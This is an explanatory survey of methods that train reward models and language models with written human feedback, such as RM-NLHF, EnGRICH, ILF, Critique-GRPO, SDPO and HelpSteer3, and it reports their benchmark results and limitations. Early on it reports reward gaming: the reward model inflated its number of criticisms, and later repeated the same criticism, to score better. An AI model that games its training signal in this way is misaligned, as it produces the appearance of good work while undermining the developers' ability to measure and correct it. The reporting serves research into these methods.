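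RM-NLHF compares critiques more coarsely. A language model picks out the core arguments in the human critique and in the reward model's critique, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, that error is the only argument that counts on the human side. The language model then calculates an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's arguments that match) and recall (the share of the human arguments that it found):

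F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A correct verdict receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus if F1 is above 0.5. An incorrect verdict receives 0, and an output in the wrong format receives −1. When the researchers also gave the bonus for incorrect verdicts, critique quality stagnated or fell late in training.

To check whether this comparison identifies good critiques, the researchers labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5 mini, the inexpensive model they used in training, agreed with 42 of their labels (86%) when it compared core arguments, but with only 49% when it judged the critiques without the human text. The difference is a strong argument for including the human text, but with so few examples, the 86% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

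The reward model also learned to game the comparison. An early version used recall alone, and the model learned to produce too many criticisms, which made it more likely to match human ones. When the comparison used F1 instead, the model learned late in training to repeat the same criticism. The researchers then made the comparison check for repetition first.

Their training data contained 36,255 pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and about 128,000 pairs from other datasets with labels only. In an experiment with half the HelpSteer3 critiques hidden, using outcome reward for every pair worked better than the simplest mixed approach, which gave the bonus where a human critique existed and used outcome reward everywhere else. The researchers attribute the difference to the conflict between the two reward schemes.

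MetaRM is a second reward model that judges critiques. It has the same architecture as the first but outputs a single number. It learns from the pairs with human critiques to predict the reward a critique would receive, then supplies the bonus for the other pairs. Because the critiques change as training progresses, MetaRM has to keep learning alongside the first model. A version that stopped learning became less accurate over time. When MetaRM kept learning, training on half the human critiques worked about as well as training on all of them.

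The overall gain in accuracy was modest: on seven benchmarks, the seven-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4 with the bonus and 61.6 without it. (The paper gives 64.8 for the first average, which does not match its seven individual scores.) The difference was larger when the researchers used the two reward models to train a language model. Averaged over four language models acting as judges, the version trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain the result.

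Words such as "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" also became more common in the critiques, while the outcome-only model used "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" more often. Critiques that point out faults could be more useful to a developer, provided the faults are real.

### Predicting the list itself

MetaRM reduces a critique to one number, which shows that the reward model's critique was poor but not what it missed. EnGRICH, a method from Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent, keeps that information in a checklist. It also learns to write checklists for response pairs without human critiques. Li and colleagues used 12,000 pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 pairs with labels only.

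A component called MetaCritic creates a checklist and grades critiques against it. Its first part takes a request and two answers and generates one to five keypoints that a good critique should cover. This part is trained on lists that a larger language model extracted from human critiques. The second part marks each keypoint as a match, missing or incorrect. Suppose the keypoint is that answer B gives 3009.6 for 50 × 4.18 × 12, when the right result is 2508. The second part marks it as a match if the critique points out this error, missing if the critique only calls B less detailed, and incorrect if the critique describes B's calculation as correct.

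With m matches, u missing keypoints and e incorrect ones, the score is

Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With three matched keypoints, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 6/(6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If the critique had left out the point it got wrong, the score would have been 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. A correct verdict scores 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, or 1.33 in the first case, and an incorrect verdict scores 0.

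EnGRICH also uses the keypoints when the model gets a pair wrong every time. Training compares eight attempts at each pair. If all eight reach the wrong verdict, they all receive 0, and the algorithm can't distinguish between them. EnGRICH then picks one attempt at random and has the model revise it using the keypoints and their marks. The instructions don't include the correct verdict or indicate that the attempt was wrong, so the model can't simply switch its choice.

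If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original attempt. Suppose it earns 1.33. The group average is then 0.17, so the revision is 1.17 above average and the other seven attempts are each 0.17 below. Training makes the revised critique more likely given only the original request and answers, because the model won't have the keypoints later. MetaCritic is not needed after training.

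Li and colleagues compared EnGRICH with other methods on seven benchmarks, using two starting models. These are the average scores:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Direct preference optimization | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| Outcome reward | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| The Qwen team's reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
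| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH had the highest average by about three points. Imitating the human critiques did worse than any other training method for both models, which agrees with NVIDIA's 2024 result. More surprisingly, the two earlier checklist methods roughly tied with outcome reward, although both had clearly beaten it in their own papers.

There are partial explanations for this. The Qwen team's reward needs a human rationale for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. It nearly matched outcome reward with a fifth of the data, which is not a bad result. RM-NLHF had all 60,000, but its original experiments used about 164,000 pairs and different starting models. Methods also commonly do less well when the developers of a competing method run them. Still, this paper is the only one of the three that compares all the methods on the same starting models, and its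 results suggest that the gains from matching human reasons are less dependable than the original results implied.

To find out which parts of EnGRICH matter, Li and colleagues removed them one at a time. The second column averages the seven benchmark scores for Gemma3-12B. The third gives the share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique, by the same definition as in RM-NLHF but with GPT-5.5 making the comparison:

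| Version of EnGRICH | Average score | Flawed critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.3 | 17.1% |
| No guided revision | 69.3 | 19.9% |
| No reward for keypoints | 68.2 | 25.8% |
| Keypoints used only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1% |
| Keypoint writer stops learning before the main training | 66.7 | 23.0% |

In the version shown in the last row, the keypoint writer had learned only from the lists extracted from human critiques, and the resulting reward model scored slightly below the 67.4 of plain outcome reward. So most of the benefit depended on training the keypoint writer further. This further training rewards a list for ranking the model's critiques in the right order. Where a human critique exists, the list extracted from it helps determine that order. For the other 48,000 pairs, the only requirement is that critiques with a correct verdict rank above those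 with an incorrect one.

Much of the signal on those 48,000 pairs therefore comes from ordinary preference labels. But when Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 labels and varied the number of human critiques from zero to 12,000, both the benchmark scores and the quality of the generated critiques improved with more human critiques. In this setup, the human critiques seem to serve mainly as a starting point that the labels then refine.

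A language model trained with the EnGRICH reward model also improved. Its score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow precise instructions, rose from 84.8 to 87.1. Training with outcome reward, RM-NLHF or the Qwen team's reward instead slightly lowered the score.

### Generated reasons and no human reasons

Another way to get more out of human text is to train a model to write more of it. In *GRAM-R2*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) used about 40,500 examples with rationales to train a model to explain a preference when told which answer had won. They then used it to write rationales for a million labeled pairs. Explaining a known choice is easier than making one, so they needed far fewer examples than for a full reward model.

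To avoid stock phrases, the researchers generated several rationales for each pair and chose among them with a formula favoring text that is likely given the particular answers but unlikely on its own. "Response A is clearer and more helpful" scores badly because it would fit almost any pair. The reward model trained on these rationales then labeled 1.5 million more pairs itself in three rounds, while the explaining model wrote the rationales. This reward model, built from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 6.9 points higher on RM-Bench than an ordinary generative reward model. However, the explaining model will write a justification even for a wrong label.

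*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels or critiques from humans. Its reward model judges each pair eight times, and the majority verdict is combined with the model's verdicts from earlier rounds to form a substitute label. The model's critiques that most resemble the others receive a small bonus if their verdict agrees with this label. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 73.5 on five benchmarks, compared with 72.5 for the same model trained by reinforcement learning on existing labels.

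This result makes it harder to attribute every improvement from rewarding critiques to human reasons. Some of the benefit may come from making a model's critiques more stable, which doesn't require a person. But agreement among a model's critiques can't reveal an error they all share. If all eight overlook the wrong year in the bridge summary, the bonus still rewards their agreement.

### When the human list is incomplete or wrong

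The three checklist methods depend on the human reasons being the right ones, with nothing important missing. This fails in one of the Qwen team's own examples, where a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Answer A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe. One evaluator correctly noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas; Douglas Hurd served in Thatcher's cabinet. GPT-5 discarded this remark as extraneous when it turned the comments into a list.

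GPT-5 also judged the pair and gave four reasons. The second, that answer A had turned to Howe and left out Douglas Hurd, matched none of the three human reasons on the list. The other three matched all of them, so GPT-5 still scored 100% for rationale consistency, which only measures how many human reasons a model finds. The training reward uses average precision, which drops when an unmatched reason comes before a matched one. With matches in first, third and fourth place, average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81. Leaving out the point about Hurd would have raised it to 1. That point was true, but an invented fault in second place would have lowered the reward by the same amount.

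RM-NLHF can penalize extra reasons even more. Suppose the human critique names one fatal error, and the reward model finds it along with two other serious faults. Recall is 1 but precision is 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The bonus requires more than 0.5, so the model's critique gets no more reward than one that missed the fatal error. It would also count as flawed in the statistics on right verdicts with bad reasons.

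EnGRICH has the opposite problem because Keypoint-F1 counts only the keypoints on the list, so it doesn't penalize extra reasons, whether sound or false. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures quality relative to the list and MetaCritic's marks. They add that a successful revision reaches the right verdict but may have no better evidence than before.

A reason on the list can also be debatable. In the advertisement example, answer A supposedly breaks the 100-character limit, but its first slogan has about 120 characters with hashtags and about 95 without, and the other slogans are also under 100 without them. The user never said whether the limit was in characters or words, and the Qwen team's paper calls it a word count at one point. A model that took it as a word limit would find no violation and lose credit for a reasonable interpretation.

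Despite these problems, the gains on JudgeBench suggest that learning to look for the faults people mention also helps a model find errors on questions with a definite answer. Matters of taste have no such answer to check against. The Qwen team's lists leave out points on which evaluators contradicted each other, and its creative-writing test excludes cases where they disagreed. The RM-NLHF researchers warn that HelpSteer3 critiques may not transfer well to groups with different regional or cultural preferences. A reward model trained on these lists could learn to treat one group's reasons as correct, and a high consistency score would not reveal this.

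## Training on answers revised from written feedback

The checklist methods use evaluators' reasons to train a reward model, which then scores a language model's answers. A more direct approach is to correct an answer according to the feedback and train the language model on the corrected version. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had a model make the corrections, so people only had to write the comments.

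### The 2022 method

The researchers took 100 posts from Reddit and had InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, summarize each one. Two of the researchers wrote feedback on the summaries. One post came from a woman who suspected her boyfriend of lying, and InstructGPT summarized it as a question about whether she should ask her "committed boyfriend" if he had lied about visiting an old flame. The feedback was to remove "committed", because the post did not emphasize it, and to mention that the visit would have been early in the relationship, that the boyfriend had already denied it, and that he had lied to her before.

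InstructGPT then received the post, the summary and the feedback, and wrote 20 revisions, because revisions vary in quality and some ignore the feedback. Software chose the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, on the assumption that feedback often describes what the improved text should look like. In the example, the chosen revision made all the changes above. When InstructGPT revised the summary without the feedback, it kept the word "committed".

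Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revisions from the post alone, without the first summary or the feedback. The model therefore had to learn to write the better summary on its first attempt, so it needs no feedback when in use.

This method requires a model that can follow feedback, and few models could do so in 2022. The researchers tested this ability by asking models to remove up to three specified offensive words from a sentence. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.7% of the time.

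On 100 new posts, an evaluator who was also one of the researchers compared model summaries with the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. The evaluator preferred the summaries from the model fine-tuned on revisions 51% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 19% for the original GPT-3, 35% for InstructGPT, and 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries. The last baseline is the most informative because only the revisions set it apart from the new method. In a direct comparison between the two, the evaluator preferred the new method's summaries 57% of the time, but the standard error was five points, so the difference could be due to chance.

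There is better evidence that the feedback changed the revisions. The chosen revisions included at least one point from the feedback 72% of the time, compared with 15% for revisions written without it.

### Larger tests in 2023

Scheurer and colleagues repeated their experiment with 5,000 posts and named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). This time, they hired 31 evaluators to write feedback on the most important shortcoming of each summary they reviewed. The evaluators also compared summaries and wrote ideal ones, so the researchers could test three kinds of human data.

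Choosing the revision closest to the feedback no longer worked. It beat a random choice only 48.3% of the time, perhaps because the hired evaluators' comments were more varied than the researchers' own. The new method asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback and chose the one with the highest probability of "yes". That revision beat a random choice 56% of the time. The longest revision beat a random choice 65% of the time, so the evaluators' preference for detail may explain some of the results.

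The next table shows how often evaluators preferred each method's summaries to the human-written ones, in two separate evaluations:

| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% | not included |
| Fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3% | not included |
| Fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuned on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
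| Fine-tuned to write feedback, then a revision | not included | 26.1% |
| Best of 64 summaries, chosen by a reward model | not reported | 45.1% |
| ILF and best of 64 | not included | 50.8% |

These percentages are not comparable with the 51% from 2022, because the human summaries were much better this time. Evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' own summaries 72% of the time.

Fine-tuning on revisions worked about as well as fine-tuning on summaries people had written from scratch. The reward model, trained on preference labels, helped more than the feedback, although it required generating 64 summaries per post. Combining the reward model with the feedback gave the best result, so the model apparently learned something from the feedback that it did not learn from the labels. But with only 100 pieces of feedback, ILF did worse than the instruction-trained GPT-3, so the main result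 from 2022 did not replicate.

The comments themselves also had only a modest effect on overall preference. When the researchers asked the model to improve a summary without any feedback, evaluators preferred the result to the original 59.4% of the time. With feedback this rose to 63.9%, and choosing among five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Feedback had a larger effect on the specific fault the evaluator had named, which a randomly chosen revision fixed in 49.6% of cases with feedback and 30.8% without.

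*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied ILF to short Python programs. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, could be used to choose which revisions to keep. The starting model, CodeGen-Mono, has 6.1 billion parameters and had failed all 30 attempts at 321 of the 974 tasks. For each of these 321 tasks, a person picked one failed program, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and made a minimal repair.

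CodeGen-Mono was too weak to revise its programs from feedback alone: only 2% of its attempts passed. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy on 44 examples, each containing a program, feedback and a human repair. They then gave this copy human feedback on 128 other tasks, and it produced a working program for 61% of them. Fine-tuning the original model on 78 of these programs raised its success rate on new tasks from 26% to 36%, compared with 33% after fine-tuning on the human repairs and 22% after fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. They suspect that the dataset's solutions were less like what the model would write, and so harder to learn from.

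When InstructGPT wrote both the feedback and the revisions, the success rate was at most 25%, lower than with no fine-tuning. In a sample of its comments, 14% wrongly indicated that nothing needed correcting and 8% were irrelevant. InstructGPT dates from 2022, and Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model feedback to narrow. The source of the revisions also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the value of human feedback. In a cleaner test, CodeGen-Mono received comments written for other tasks, and the share of tasks it repaired within ten attempts fell from 13.8% to 4.0%.

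### Falcon as an editor

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), Jin, Mehri and colleagues at Amazon fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model with 40 billion parameters, to critique an answer and then revise it at inference time. For the training data, people wrote a critique and a revised version of each of 1,000 answers, and a second person reviewed each record.

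GPT-4 judged Falcon's revisions of ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions. The revisions had a win rate over the originals of 56.6% after one round, 61.9% after two and 65.9% after five. Human evaluators gave a similar win rate of 58.2%. Eighty questions are few for a margin this small, but the result is still notable because Falcon is a much weaker model than ChatGPT. Falcon did poorly on mathematics and programming, which its training data did not cover.

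Human evaluators also compared versions of the model trained without some of the data. In 58.5% of comparisons, they preferred a model trained on pairs of original and revised answers to one trained only on the revised answers. Adding the critiques gave a further, smaller advantage, and evaluators preferred the full version to the one trained on pairs in 54% of comparisons. Much of the benefit thus came from training on a worse answer followed by a better one.

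### Feedback too vague to revise from

Jin and colleagues told their evaluators to point out the faulty sentence or phrase and explain why it was a problem, and to avoid remarks such as "the response is flawed". One of Chen and colleagues' tasks shows why specific feedback matters. The task asks for a function that adds the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but the model's program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers, whether or not they are positive.

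The feedback explained that the code adds the smallest three numbers instead of the smallest three positive ones, and continued, "It needs to disregard negatives and 0." The revised program removes those numbers before sorting. For the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 8, the old program returns −2 and the new one returns the correct sum, 15. A comment such as "The function gives the wrong sum for some lists" would also have been true, but it wouldn't have identified the lists. The task's own example wouldn't have helped, because it contains only positive numbers and the old program correctly returns 37.

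Feedback can also cover too much for a weak model to use. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the more bugs a comment addressed, the less often the revised program passed its tests. They suggest giving the model one correction at a time, though programs with many bugs are presumably harder to repair whatever the feedback.

A capable model may be able to work out what a vague comment refers to. Jin and colleagues had ChatGPT write a detailed and a vague critique of each of 551 faulty answers, then gave Falcon one or the other. ChatGPT scored how well Falcon's revisions satisfied the detailed critique. They scored 4.89 out of 5 when Falcon had seen only the vague critique and 4.90 when it had seen the detailed one. ChatGPT gave nearly everything a score close to 5, so the test may have been too lenient. The questions were also mostly common knowledge. A model told that an answer on the causes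 of the First World War omits a significant one can guess that the missing cause is the arms race, but it can't guess a user's unstated wishes this way.

Detail also lets someone check the feedback. According to one detailed critique, photosynthesis uses twelve molecules of water, not six, for every six of carbon dioxide. But six is correct in the usual equation, which counts only the net amount of water. The vague version mentions "a minor error", which nobody could confirm or refute.

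### Critiques in reinforcement learning

These early experiments mostly collected feedback once and fine-tuned on the results. Work from 2025 and 2026 instead uses text feedback during reinforcement learning, where the model keeps making new attempts as it improves. The feedback in these newer experiments comes from other models or from software. Models with seven or eight billion parameters can now revise their own answers from a critique.

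*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Critique-GRPO. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the group average. Like EnGRICH's guided revision, Critique-GRPO is meant for questions on which every attempt fails. After ordinary training, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions.

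For such a question, the model revises each attempt after receiving a critique of it. Some of the revisions, preferably correct ones, are added to the group. A correct revision scores above the average, so training makes the model more likely to give that answer to the original question without the critique, for the same reason as in the 2022 method.

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of critique. Fixed rules produced the first two from an answer key, and GPT-4o wrote the third. The middle column covers the questions that the model had kept failing after ordinary training, and the last is the average over eight benchmarks after training with each kind of critique:

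| Critique | Failed questions solved by revising | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (best version of GRPO) | not applicable | 42.7 |
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% | 44.6 |
| The same, with the correct answer | 6.9% | 45.3 |
| Step-by-step assessment | 55.4% | 47.1 |

The step-by-step critiques were by far the most useful for revising, but the differences after training were much smaller. Fine-tuning once on correct revisions, which is close to the 2022 method, averaged only 35.2. GRPO without any critiques reached 42.7, so most of that gap comes from reinforcement learning rather than the feedback.

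The researchers also added the parts of their method one at a time. Language feedback with a randomly chosen revision added 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions added 0.7. Giving more weight to words in the revisions to which the model had assigned low probability added another 3.1. About 2.2 points of that last gain came from one benchmark of 40 competition problems, on which the model solved seven more, so its size is quite uncertain. A larger Qwen model averaged 68.1 when it critiqued its own attempts, almost the same as the 68.3 it reached with critiques from GPT-4o.

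Song and colleagues found a related way to use feedback to improve a model's first answers. A large Qwen model comments on the first attempts of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, which then tries again. The researchers train Llama to give the second attempt in response to the original request. They compare each second attempt's score with the average score of the first attempts, because comparing second attempts with one another fails when the feedback works well. For example, if a quarter of the first attempts are right and all the second attempts are, the second attempts all have the same score, but each is 0.75 above the average for the first attempts.

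This method, a form of self-distillation, raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for reinforcement learning on scores alone. The gain on a mathematics benchmark was much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8%. Replacing the comments with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct gave worse results. Fine-tuning only on successful revisions also gave worse results, partly because the model then learns nothing from the failed ones.

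Song and colleagues also trained Llama to predict the comments alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. With this training, Llama scored even higher on the puzzles (88.0%) and the mathematics benchmark (56.7%). In 2023, training a model to write feedback had lowered the quality of summaries, but that model had to write feedback before every revision. Llama predicted comments only during training, as an extra exercise.

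### Learning without writing a revision

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, leave out the revision. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has the model reread its own answer with the feedback in view and calculates how likely each token now seems. The training signal for token t of answer y to request x, given feedback f, is

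A_t = log [π(y_t | x, f, y_<t) / π(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the token, and y_<t is the answer up to that point. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes one that includes n. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the model sees this feedback, it assigns a lower probability to the "+ 1" that extends the range to n. If the probability of the plus sign drops from 0.8 to 0.1, the signal is log(0.1/0.8) = −2.08, and training makes the model less likely to write it there. Most other tokens are about as likely as before, so training hardly changes their probabilities. Ordinary GRPO would give every token in the answer the same signal.

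In the main programming experiment, the feedback was error messages and failed tests. SDPO reached 48.8% on recent contest problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO and 42.7% for fine-tuning on successful revised answers. The text feedback alone did not produce this gain. In a shorter run, SDPO reached 39.9% with only test output, 42.6% with one of the model's own correct solutions instead, and 48.3% with both. The method also depends on how well the model can use feedback. It helped larger models most, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did worse with SDPO than with GRPO.

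*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) also trains the model to get better at turning the feedback it reads into corrections. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) reports that self-distillation alone gives AI agents only modest gains, and recommends also training them to predict the feedback, much as Song and colleagues do. *MulFeRL* (2026) includes a version of SDPO that uses comments from GPT-4o instead of test results.

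### What carries over to human feedback

All of these training algorithms could use human comments in place of GPT-4o's, and the 2023 experiments showed that models can learn from revisions based on human comments. An evaluator's explanation is probably also more useful than a bare "incorrect", since it too can locate a fault or suggest a correction. The size of the advantage may differ, though, because GPT-4o's critiques go through a solution step by step, while the human comments on summaries averaged about 20 tokens.

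The results for mathematics and code also depend on being able to check the revised answer. Only 60% of the step-by-step critiques in Zhang and colleagues' test were valid, but a bad critique does limited damage if a revision earns a reward only when its answer is right. A summary has no answer key, so if an evaluator wrongly "corrects" a date, the model may put the error into its revision and then learn from it, unless a reward model or another person detects the error.

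Timing is a more practical obstacle, because reinforcement learning requires comments on the model's latest attempts while training is running. At three minutes per comment, about what the summaries took, 10,000 comments would take 500 hours. Chen and colleagues paid $23 for each programming example, which took an average of 27 minutes, including the repair. Fine-tuning on revisions is less effective in these comparisons, but evaluators can write all the feedback for it in advance.

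## HelpSteer3: feedback by one person, edits by another

In ILF, people wrote the feedback and a model wrote the revision. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people do both, but gave the two jobs to separate groups. NVIDIA released the data in March 2025 with two models trained on it, one that writes feedback and one that edits. Another model drafts the answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model revises it before the user sees a reply. The system therefore generates new feedback for every answer, as Falcon did in Jin and colleagues' experiment, instead of using feedback only in training.

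### How people wrote the feedback

The feedback comes from the same project as the short justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference. More than 7,000 people in over 80 countries took part. Each evaluator commented on two answers to the same request in turn, and could go back to the first comment after reading the second answer. According to the researchers, seeing both answers kept people from being too harsh about minor faults.

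Evaluators had to write each piece of feedback in 2 to 10 sentences and 50 to 250 words, and in English even if the answer was in another language. NVIDIA also reminded them of faults they might overlook, such as missing explanatory comments and departures from Google's style guides in code. For tasks in languages other than English, the reminder was to check whether the answer was in the language the user expected. Evaluators could check facts on the internet but could not use language models. The average piece of feedback has 438 characters, which is near the lower limit. Feedback on code is longer, at 519 characters, probably because evaluators can point to concrete faults.

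Each piece of feedback had to begin with "The response is", followed by "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" and then "helpful". Software can therefore extract a five-point rating from the text and use it to sort the feedback. The researchers also used the ratings to remove outliers, much as they had in HelpSteer2-Preference. For each answer, they kept the feedback with the three closest ratings, but dropped the whole set if those three included both "slightly" and "perfectly".

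NVIDIA's dataset page also has longer feedback on the word-reversing program discussed earlier. Two of the three evaluators name the step missing from the second answer, which is not mentioned in any of the short justifications, and one correctly points to line 15 of the code.

The outlier filter can miss false feedback, as it did for the first answer. One evaluator complained that the program doesn't reverse the words, reverse the letters or enforce a 20-word limit, but it does all three. This evaluator rated the answer slightly helpful, and the others rated it partially and mostly helpful. These ratings were close enough for the complaint to stay in the data.

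### How other people edited the answers

NVIDIA sent the three pieces of feedback on an answer to a separate pool of people, who edited the answer. The pools also differed in where people lived. For general requests, Mexico accounts for 44% of the editing data but only 3% of the feedback data. The researchers preferred three pieces of feedback to one because people who agree on how helpful an answer is may still notice different faults.

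HelpSteer3 left out answers that most evaluators had rated perfectly helpful, since editors could not meaningfully improve them, and answers that most had rated not helpful, since those would have needed a complete rewrite. The final data include feedback on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461. Without the perfectly helpful answers, the edit model probably got little practice in leaving a good answer alone.

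Editors also wrote a short summary of their changes, but NVIDIA had not asked them to record which feedback they had followed. A model trained on edits that ignore some of the feedback could learn to ignore it too, so the researchers used the summaries to filter the feedback. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct each piece of feedback with the change summary, asked whether the summary addressed the issues in the feedback, and removed the piece from the training example if the answer was no. They also removed feedback that called the response perfectly helpful, because it contains nothing to act on. This left an average of 2.3 pieces of feedback per edit.

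In one record, a user asks for an explanation of product purchase patterns for airlines, and the model answers mostly with database queries. Two evaluators object that the response doesn't explain the patterns. The third warns that MONTH() and YEAR() can be slow. The editor reports in the change summary having added explanations of booking times, revenue and seasonal demand, and having replaced both functions with EXTRACT(). All three pieces of feedback would pass the check.

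But the check relies on the editor's account and doesn't test whether the changes are good. This editor says the new queries are compatible with different databases, but one query uses DATEDIFF, which works differently from one database to another. The word "Conclusion" also ended up inside a code block. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) judges critiques more strictly, by whether the revising model uses the feedback and improves the aspect that the feedback addressed.

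### Edits that ignored the feedback

Early in the project, many editors changed what they thought was wrong instead of what the feedback mentioned. NVIDIA acknowledges that it had not clearly told its supplier to follow the feedback. Wang and colleagues add that these editors disagreed with the feedback, and that the feedback writers were right much more often in the cases the researchers inspected. They suggest that editors had an incentive to overlook serious faults because fixing them takes more work. Someone who only writes feedback doesn't have to fix the faults they point out. This is a good argument for dividing the work, but the researchers did not test whether dividing it works better than having one person do both jobs.

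The supplier later redid some of the edits, which gave NVIDIA 3,274 answers with both a bad edit and a good one. "Good" means only that the edit follows the feedback. In one example, the answer explains destination weddings in a numbered list, and an evaluator objects that "unique experiences" doesn't need its own point. The good edit removes only that point. The bad edit also cuts a point about the local economy and adds advice on vendor prices and symbolic ceremonies.

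Bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by 33. The researchers attribute this to deleting text being easier than writing it. But the change in length doesn't reliably show whether a single edit is good, because it varies by several hundred characters in both groups.

An edit that follows the feedback may also be less reliable than one that doesn't. In another example, a model describes Power Gum as a chewing gum made by Power Gum LLC. The user replies "No", and the model apologizes for making this up. One evaluator comments that Power Gum is a fishing accessory. The good edit adds the fishing product but repeats the claim about Power Gum LLC. The bad edit contains only an apology and a statement that the model has no information about the maker. NVIDIA notes that a bad edit may still improve an answer, but these pairs were meant to teach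 a model to make only the changes requested.

### How the models learn and work together

Both models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the feedback model to reproduce human feedback on an answer, and the edit model to reproduce the human edit when given the request, the answer and the feedback. They included the feedback in every possible order, so three pieces gave six versions, to teach the edit model that the order doesn't matter.

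After this training, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. The human editors had not done this. The researchers suspect that this happens because fine-tuning calculates loss token by token. If an editor changes 20 words in a 300-word answer, a model that copies the original will still match 280 of the 300 words, or 93%, without using the feedback.

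*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports similar behavior in models that received exact feedback on a text's length. Some changed the length too little, and others hardly changed it. Larger models were not consistently better.

NVIDIA used the good and bad edits to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning with that model stopped the copying. The researchers paired each good edit with the bad edit of the same answer, and again with the unedited answer, then trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The bad edits were probably important, because a reward model that had seen only unedited answers as negative examples might have learned to reward any change.

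When the system is in use, the feedback model writes ten pieces of feedback on the draft. Software discards any that describe the draft as perfectly helpful and passes up to three of the rest, chosen at random, to the edit model. In an example from NVIDIA (2025), a user asks how far the Earth is from the Sun, and the draft gives the distance as 93 million miles. The feedback is that the answer should also give the distance in astronomical units and explain how it varies. The edited answer does both, and adds the distance in kilometers and the closest and farthest distances. It is more informative, but some users would have preferred the single-sentence draft.

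### Results with and without feedback

The researchers used three tests, all with a version of GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 mostly simple requests, and its score is a win rate against another model, corrected for answer length. MT Bench has 80 questions of medium difficulty, each with a follow-up, and the judge scores answers from 1 to 10. Arena Hard measures how often the judge prefers the tested model's answer over one from an older GPT-4, and more than half of its requests involve programming.

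The table shows the results when NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct writes the draft:

| Setup | AlpacaEval | MT Bench | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 57.6 | 8.98 | 85.0 |
| Trained feedback and edit models | 62.8 | 9.16 | 87.0 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 9.12 | 86.4 |
| Edit model trained and used without feedback | 67.4 | 9.14 | 84.5 |
| Trained feedback model, drafting model edits | 66.2 | 8.94 | 85.4 |
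| Drafting model writes feedback and edits | 64.6 | 9.11 | 84.6 |

The best test of the feedback compares the two edit models trained without reinforcement learning, one with feedback and one without. With feedback, the score was 1.9 points higher on Arena Hard but 3.0 points lower on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with difficult requests but not with simple ones. This is plausible, since answers to difficult requests can have more faults that a general instruction to improve the answer won't identify. But the evidence is weak, because the margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points either way and overlap.

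The full system helped weaker drafting models much more. It raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, and Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 47.5 to 76.2. Gemma's gain may come largely from having a bigger model rewrite its answers. That doesn't explain Llama's gain, because the feedback and edit models were built from Llama itself. The researchers did not repeat the no-feedback test for either model, so the editing training alone may account for much of the improvement.

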